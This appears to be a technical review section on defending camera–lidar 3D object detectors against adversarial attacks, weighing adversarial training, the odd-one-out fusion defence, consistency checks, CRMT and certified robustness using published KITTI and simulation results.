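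Adversarial training gave the best protection against disappearance. Like both MaxSSN versions, it also lowered AP on clean data, but Park and colleagues don't report by how much. The attack success rate counts only objects that the detector found before the attack, so a large drop in clean detections could make the defence look better than it is. Only a very large drop would cancel the benefit, though. For example, if ordinary AVOD found 90 of 100 vehicles and the adversarially trained version found only 70, about 5 of the 90 would still be detected under attack, compared with about 26 of the 70.

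The attacks had no fixed limit on distortion, and Park and colleagues don't report how much distortion the attacks needed against each defence. A defence that forced the attacker to make changes five times as large would be valuable even if the attack success rate stayed the same.

They adapted their adversarial training from a method by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, and suggest that a better algorithm might provide more robustness. Li and colleagues re-tested Zhang and Wang's method on camera-only detectors and found that it did no better than plain adversarial training. They gained much more robustness by changing the backbone than by changing how they chose the training attack.

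These results agree with the finding that adversarial training on images makes AVOD somewhat more robust to image attacks. Park and colleagues attacked only the image, so their results can't show whether the training also reduced robustness to lidar attacks.

### Other detectors and newer evidence

Adversarial training worked much better for MMF, the detector that Tu and colleagues attacked with an object on a vehicle's roof. Optimising a new object for every update would have taken too long, so they kept one object throughout training and improved it five times for each update of the network. On XENITH, this reduced the attack's overall success rate from 49.76% to 14.97% and lowered clean AP by only about half a point. Adding layers that smooth the image features reduced the success rate further, to 10.82%.

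The restricted attack is probably one reason the training had only a small downside. The object covers a small part of the scene, as in box-restricted training, and the same object has to work on every vehicle. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the choice of threat model matters, but MMF was also trained against an easier attack. Tu and colleagues warn that the defence may not carry over to other perturbations. The defence also helped much more with hidden vehicles than with false ones. With the smoothing layers, the attack's success rate fell from 43.15% to 3.57% for hiding vehicles, but only from 11.77% to 7.53% for creating false ones, partly because some false detections result from matching pixels to the wrong lidar points.

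The object appeared in both sensors' data during training, and Tu and colleagues didn't attack the sensors separately afterwards, so their results don't show whether training on one sensor's data harms the other.

A search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that adversarially trained a camera–lidar detector, so it is unclear whether the harm recurs in newer designs such as BEVFusion. The May 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* still lists a 2022 study by Wang et al., apparently the one discussed here, under adversarial training for fusion detectors.

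Recent work on camera-only detectors is more encouraging but uses a weaker test. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) fine-tuned several camera-based detectors on 500 images of its own adversarial camouflage and recovered much of their lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks trains a detector to handle that kind of camouflage, but an attacker could still design a new pattern against the updated weights. The inner maximum in adversarial training is meant to cover that case.

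## Fusion layers that detect and exclude the perturbed input

A fusion layer can be designed to identify which source the attacker has altered and exclude it, whereas adversarial training tries to make the network tolerate perturbed data. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposes such a layer, after showing how badly standard three-source detectors fail under attack. On KITTI, the layer recovers most of the lost accuracy. That result used three sources, however, and an ordinary camera–lidar detector has only two.

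### How the odd-one-out defence works

The defence takes a trained late-fusion network with k sources, freezes its feature extractors, and replaces the fusion step with two new parts.

The first part, the "odd-one-out" network, receives the features z₁, …, zₖ from all the sources and outputs k + 1 probabilities. Each of the first k, oᵢ, is the probability that source i is perturbed and so inconsistent with the rest, and oₖ₊₁ is the probability that every source is clean.

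The second part is a set of k + 1 small fusion networks. Network eᵢ combines the features of every source except source i, while eₖ₊₁ combines them all. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities:

z_out = o₁(z)·e₁(z) + … + oₖ₊₁(z)·eₖ₊₁(z)

Perturbing source i can't change eᵢ, which never receives that source's features. It can still affect the result through the other fusion networks or by causing errors in the odd-one-out network's output. In a detector, the fusion networks and the odd-one-out network run separately at each position in the feature maps, so the layer can exclude the image in one part of the scene and use it in another.

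For each training batch, the algorithm attacks every source in turn, which gives k perturbed versions alongside the clean one. It computes each attack against the whole defended network, including the odd-one-out part. It then updates the two new parts to lower the usual detection loss on all the versions, plus a second loss for the odd-one-out network:

−log oₖ₊₁(z) − Σᵢ log oᵢ(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)

Here zᵢ* denotes the features of the attacked source. This loss needs no human labelling because the attacked source is already known.

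### One frame with three sources

Suppose a frame contains one car, and an attacker perturbs the image but not the lidar or stereo depth maps. In this simplified example, the detector reports the car only if a single fused score is positive.

| Fusion network | Sources it combines | Car score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Lidar, stereo | 4 | 0.93 |
| e₂ | Image, stereo | −8 | 0.01 |
| e₃ | Image, lidar | −8 | 0.01 |
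| e₄ | All three | −5 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum is 3.72 − 0.08 − 0.08 − 0.25 = 3.31, so the detector finds the car. If the odd-one-out network's output were less certain, with weights of 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.50, the sum would be −1.7 and the detector would miss the car.

A confident odd-one-out network isn't always enough either, because the layer reduces a suspect source's influence without removing it. With the weights in the table, an attack that pushed e₄'s score down to −80 would bring the total to about −0.4. Training on attacks should discourage such extreme outputs, but the design doesn't rule them out.

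### Results on KITTI

The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty under a ten-step PGD attack on one source, with a budget of 16/256. All the networks except the last were trained on single-source attacks. The "random" column replaces the odd-one-out network with a random one, and the last column gives the clean score of a network that uses only the two intact sources.

| Attacked source | Ensemble layer | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out | Random | Two intact sources |
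|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 90.1 | – |
| Image | 3.95 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 17.9 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth | 6.83 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 1.8 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth | 9.39 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 1.1 | 92.8 |

The odd-one-out network identified the altered source in 93.5% of image attacks, 98.2% of lidar attacks and 98.0% of stereo attacks, and it recognised clean inputs 96.2% of the time. The random version's performance collapsed much as an undefended network's does, so the improvement comes from choosing the right source, not just from training the fusion networks on attacks.

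The defended network scores 3.0 to 5.4 points below a network that never had the attacked source, so it doesn't quite meet the stricter standard for fusion. With the lidar depth under attack, it scores 87.8, while a detector using only the image scores 92.9.

The clean score of 90.6 is about 3 points below the undefended network's 93.5. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* considers this insignificant, since over three splits of the validation data the scores were 91.3 ± 2.7 with the defence and 92.8 ± 1.3 without. Some of that spread may come from splits that were harder for both networks, so comparing the two on each split could still show a small, consistent loss. False alarms are probably not the main cause, because dropping a source by mistake lowers the score only slightly on KITTI, where even random weights give a clean score of 90.1.

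Gated fusion, which Jaekyum Kim and colleagues published in 2018, also adapts to each input, multiplying each source's features by a weight computed from the current frame. Under attack, it still scores well below the odd-one-out defence. One likely reason is that the gate is trained only on the detection loss, whereas the odd-one-out network is trained with labels showing which source was attacked. The defence also has separate fusion networks for each combination of sources. No experiment tests these two differences separately.

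The study emphasises that training changes only about 3.3% of the KITTI network's parameters (6.8 million out of 208 million). This saves less computation than it seems to, because every attack step must still send a gradient back through a frozen feature extractor to reach the input. Ten steps for each of three sources require 30 such passes per batch. The saving is also specific to KITTI, since the action-recognition network has 57.9 million parameters in its trained parts and only 30.8 million in its frozen extractors.

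### Weaker results where the sources share less

KITTI suits this defence because a detector can find most cars using any one of the three sources. The action-recognition task combines video, motion and sound, which share less information. For example, sound may reveal little about which object a person is holding, so the defence can't use it to detect a false video input.

The odd-one-out network did worse there. It identified attacks on video only 73.4% of the time and recognised clean inputs as clean only 66.8% of the time. The defence raised accuracy from zero to 16.8% when video was attacked and to about 22% when motion or sound was attacked, compared with 31.4% on clean data. Networks without video, motion or sound reach 21.9%, 23.8% and 25.6% respectively. The defence therefore recovers most of the accuracy possible with the two remaining sources, but that accuracy is lower there.

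Identifying the perturbed source seems to matter less for film reviews. When the sound was attacked, accuracy was 74.5% with random weights and 73.2% with the trained odd-one-out network. The trained network did better than random weights when the attack was on video (69.9% versus 61.7%) or text (66.1% versus 63.0%).

The study argues against adversarially training whole networks, but its supplement reports results for one network trained this way, also on film reviews. That network scored 61.2% on clean data and between 69.9% and 74.4% under attack. An attack shouldn't raise accuracy, so one of these figures may be wrong, and the comparison is poor evidence that the odd-one-out defence preserves clean accuracy better.

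### Whether ten steps of PGD is a hard enough test

The attacks correctly use the gradient of the full defended network, but the defense's design could still make PGD miss a damaging perturbation. At the clean input, nearly all the weight is on the fusion network that uses every source, so PGD's first steps attack that network. Once the perturbation is large enough to detect, the weight moves to a fusion network that excludes the attacked source. The loss then drops and becomes almost flat, so the gradient gives PGD little information for its remaining steps.

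A stronger attack would raise the detection loss while keeping the odd-one-out network from identifying the perturbed input. It would use hundreds of steps from several starting points and keep the most damaging perturbation it found. The KITTI results cover only one perturbation budget, so repeating the test at smaller budgets would be another way to check the attack, and it would take less computation. Every change allowed at 4/256 is also allowed at 16/256, so a lower AP at the smaller budget would prove that the original attack had missed a more damaging perturbation.

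*MMCert* notes that strong adaptive attacks have broken most defences that lack a proof, with adversarial training as an exception. It cites a paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The odd-one-out defence combines detection with adversarial training, so this record makes it hard to predict whether the defence would hold. A brief search found no independent attempt to break it, which is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

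The study also tested other attacks, but only on action recognition. The defended network kept 24.5% to 27.1% accuracy against perturbations transferred from single-source networks, and gated fusion did almost as well. This is an easier test because the perturbations weren't designed to get past the odd-one-out network.

Another attack changed the extracted features directly. Accuracy for video was 20.8%, higher than the 16.8% under the ordinary attack, so this wasn't a harder test either. The networks' clean scores differ between the two experiments, which suggests that the study retrained them for the feature-level attack. If so, the result doesn't show that a network trained on one kind of attack resists another.

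### Why two sources are harder

Disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. If the camera features indicate an empty road and the lidar features indicate a car, an image attack could have hidden a real car, or a lidar attack could have created a false one. If both attacks lead to exactly the same features, any fusion layer must respond identically to both and be wrong in one of the two cases. A third source would usually show which input is wrong.

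A person can still recognise a car in an image perturbed by 16/256, but the feature extractor turns it into something like an empty road. The odd-one-out defence leaves the extractors frozen, so it has to rely on the other sources. A two-source detector might therefore need extractors that resist attack, which would bring back the drawbacks of adversarial training.

The odd-one-out network might still work partly with two sources if attacked features look unusual on their own. The KITTI results hint at this. When the network compared finished boxes and confidences instead of raw features, it identified image attacks only 86.8% of the time, and AP under those attacks fell from 85.1 to 77.6. The raw features evidently contain useful information beyond disagreement about objects. Testing an odd-one-out network with only one source would show how much it depends on comparison, but the study doesn't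 report such a test.

Even on KITTI, the three sources come from only two kinds of sensor, so a camera fault could corrupt both the image and the stereo depth. The odd-one-out network has no output for two bad sources, and if the image and stereo depth were wrong but consistent with each other, it might exclude the lidar, the only source still working. The experiments don't test this case, and the paper leaves extending the defence to simultaneous attacks to future work.

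Radar would be a more independent third source. Zhou found that attacks on radar did only limited damage to camera–radar object detectors, partly because these detectors filter radar points and weight them by confidence. But the attacks weren't gradient-based, and a detector that uses radar sparingly might not get enough information from it to tell which input is wrong when camera and lidar disagree.

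### Consistency checks and adaptive weights

When the sensors disagree, a fusion layer can also use earlier frames to judge which one has been perturbed. If a car was in both sensors' data a tenth of a second ago and now appears only in the lidar's, the camera input is more likely to be the perturbed one, because cars don't disappear that quickly. This works best when an attack starts suddenly. An attacker who perturbs every frame from the moment a car comes into view could keep the false data consistent over time. Zhou recommends reliability estimates for each sensor, consistency checks between sensors and fusion that adapts to both, but as ideas for future systems, not as a tested defence.

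Checks for a perturbed input can also fail when an attack changes the input's timing. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes the DejaVu attack, in which delaying the lidar by a single frame lowers mAP in 3D detection by 88.5%. Every value in the delayed frame is genuine, so the frame looks normal on its own. Comparing it with the image would reveal a mismatch but not which sensor was late.

Other attacks cause little disagreement between the sensors. The frustum attack, also covered in the survey, adds false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The image shows an object in that direction but gives only weak evidence of its distance, so the two sensors seem to agree. The attack compromised all eight perception algorithms tested, including fusion detectors, and existing defences did not detect it.

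Recent detectors adapt their weights to the input, usually to improve accuracy. *AG-Fusion* (2025) adds adaptive gates to BEVFusion and beats an earlier fusion method on KITTI by 2.4 points on moderate objects and 3.3 on hard ones. This comparison does not measure robustness to attacks. A gate trained only on natural scenes has not been trained to recognise perturbations, and an attacker can also perturb the image to influence the gate. *Safety in Embodied AI* also lists a 2026 defence by El-Fatyany for fusion 3D detectors, based on "input moderation" and tested on KITTI and c-nuScenes.

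### Strengthening both sources instead of choosing between them

A network can also become more robust without identifying the perturbed source. Yang and colleagues based a training method called CRMT on their bound for single-source attacks, which depends on each source's margin and weight. CRMT first trains the classifier with an extra penalty when either source separates the correct class poorly from the other classes. This keeps the network from relying too little on one source because the other is easier to learn from. CRMT then freezes everything except the weights given to each source and adjusts them to raise the bound.

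They tested CRMT with two sources, on clips that combine video and sound. The table shows accuracy when PGD attacks one of them.

| Training | Clean | Video attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 63.2% | 36.9% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% |
| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% |

CRMT tripled accuracy under attacks on sound, the source the ordinary network relied on most, and also improved clean accuracy. But on a dataset of colour video and motion, CRMT without adversarial training barely helped when both sources were attacked, scoring 43.3% compared with 43.1% for ordinary training.

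These scores measure performance against particular attacks and are not proven bounds, even though the method's full name includes the word "certifiable". Calculating the bound for a deep network requires its Lipschitz constants, which Yang and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. CRMT also assumes a classifier that keeps the sources separate until a final linear layer, but detectors such as BEVFusion mix them earlier.

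### What certificates guarantee

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage an attack can do. It holds even if PGD failed to find the strongest attack, but only for the kind of perturbation the proof covers.

*MMCert* certifies a network that labels each pixel of a KITTI image as drivable road or not. The network makes 100 predictions, each from a random selection of 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, out of 465,750 of each. The most common label for each pixel wins. Altering a few pixels has little effect because most selections miss them. Let q be the probability that a selection contains no altered pixel, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the winning label and its closest rival. Apart from small rounding terms, the label is certain to stay the same if

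p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q)

The left side can't exceed 1, so q must be at least one half. With these settings, that limits the guarantee to 35 altered colour pixels if the depth is clean, or 322 altered depth pixels if the image is clean. The true limits are lower, because 100 predictions give only a rough estimate of the probabilities.

The certificate assumes a limit on the number of altered pixels, so it guarantees nothing against PGD, which changes every pixel slightly. The network also receives only 2% of the colour pixels and 0.2% of the depth pixels, which severely limits its ability to detect a distant pedestrian. *MMCert* recommends keeping fewer pixels from the source that is easier to attack, if clean accuracy doesn't suffer.

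*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies actual camera–lidar detectors, but against changes in the scene. The car in front may turn by up to 30 degrees or stand anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. The method adds random noise to both inputs many times and takes the median of the detector's outputs, which changes more slowly than the output of a single run. It then divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees and proves that the guarantee also holds between steps. Certifying one scene takes 600,000 runs of the detector, all before deployment.

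The table shows what share of 62 simulated scenes have a guarantee. "Found" means the detector reports the car with at least 80% confidence, and "placed" means the predicted box overlaps the true box by at least 50%.

| Detector | Input | Found, ±20° | Placed, ±20° | Found, ±30° | Placed, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
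| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 69.4% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The figures in the paper's introduction, 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified overlap under rotation, come from two different detectors, and FocalsConv has no guarantee for its boxes. Lidar-only SECOND has the best guarantee for box position for rotations up to 20 degrees, so fusion isn't always better.

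The added noise reduced detection at smaller rotations. Under rotations of up to 20 degrees, ordinary CLOCs still detected the car in every scene, while the version with added noise detected it in half of them. At 30 degrees, the noise raised the share of scenes in which the car was detected from 3.2% to 50.0%.

A turning car changes both inputs together, so these guarantees don't cover single-source attacks, but the underlying formula also applies when only the image is perturbed. If the perturbation has length M and the image noise has standard deviation σ, the median output under attack is no lower than the Φ(−M/σ) quantile of the noisy outputs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

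Huang and colleagues don't work out this case, but their settings allow a rough calculation. Their images are 64 by 87 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every colour value by 2/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.0, four times the noise level of 0.25. The guarantee would then depend on the worst one in 40,000 noisy outputs, which 1,000 samples can't estimate. Those samples could support a budget of at most about 1.4/255 per colour value. For the 1280 by 380 images in the odd-one-out experiments, the same calculation gives about 0.15/255, less than a hundredth of the 16/256 that the odd-one-out defence was tested against.
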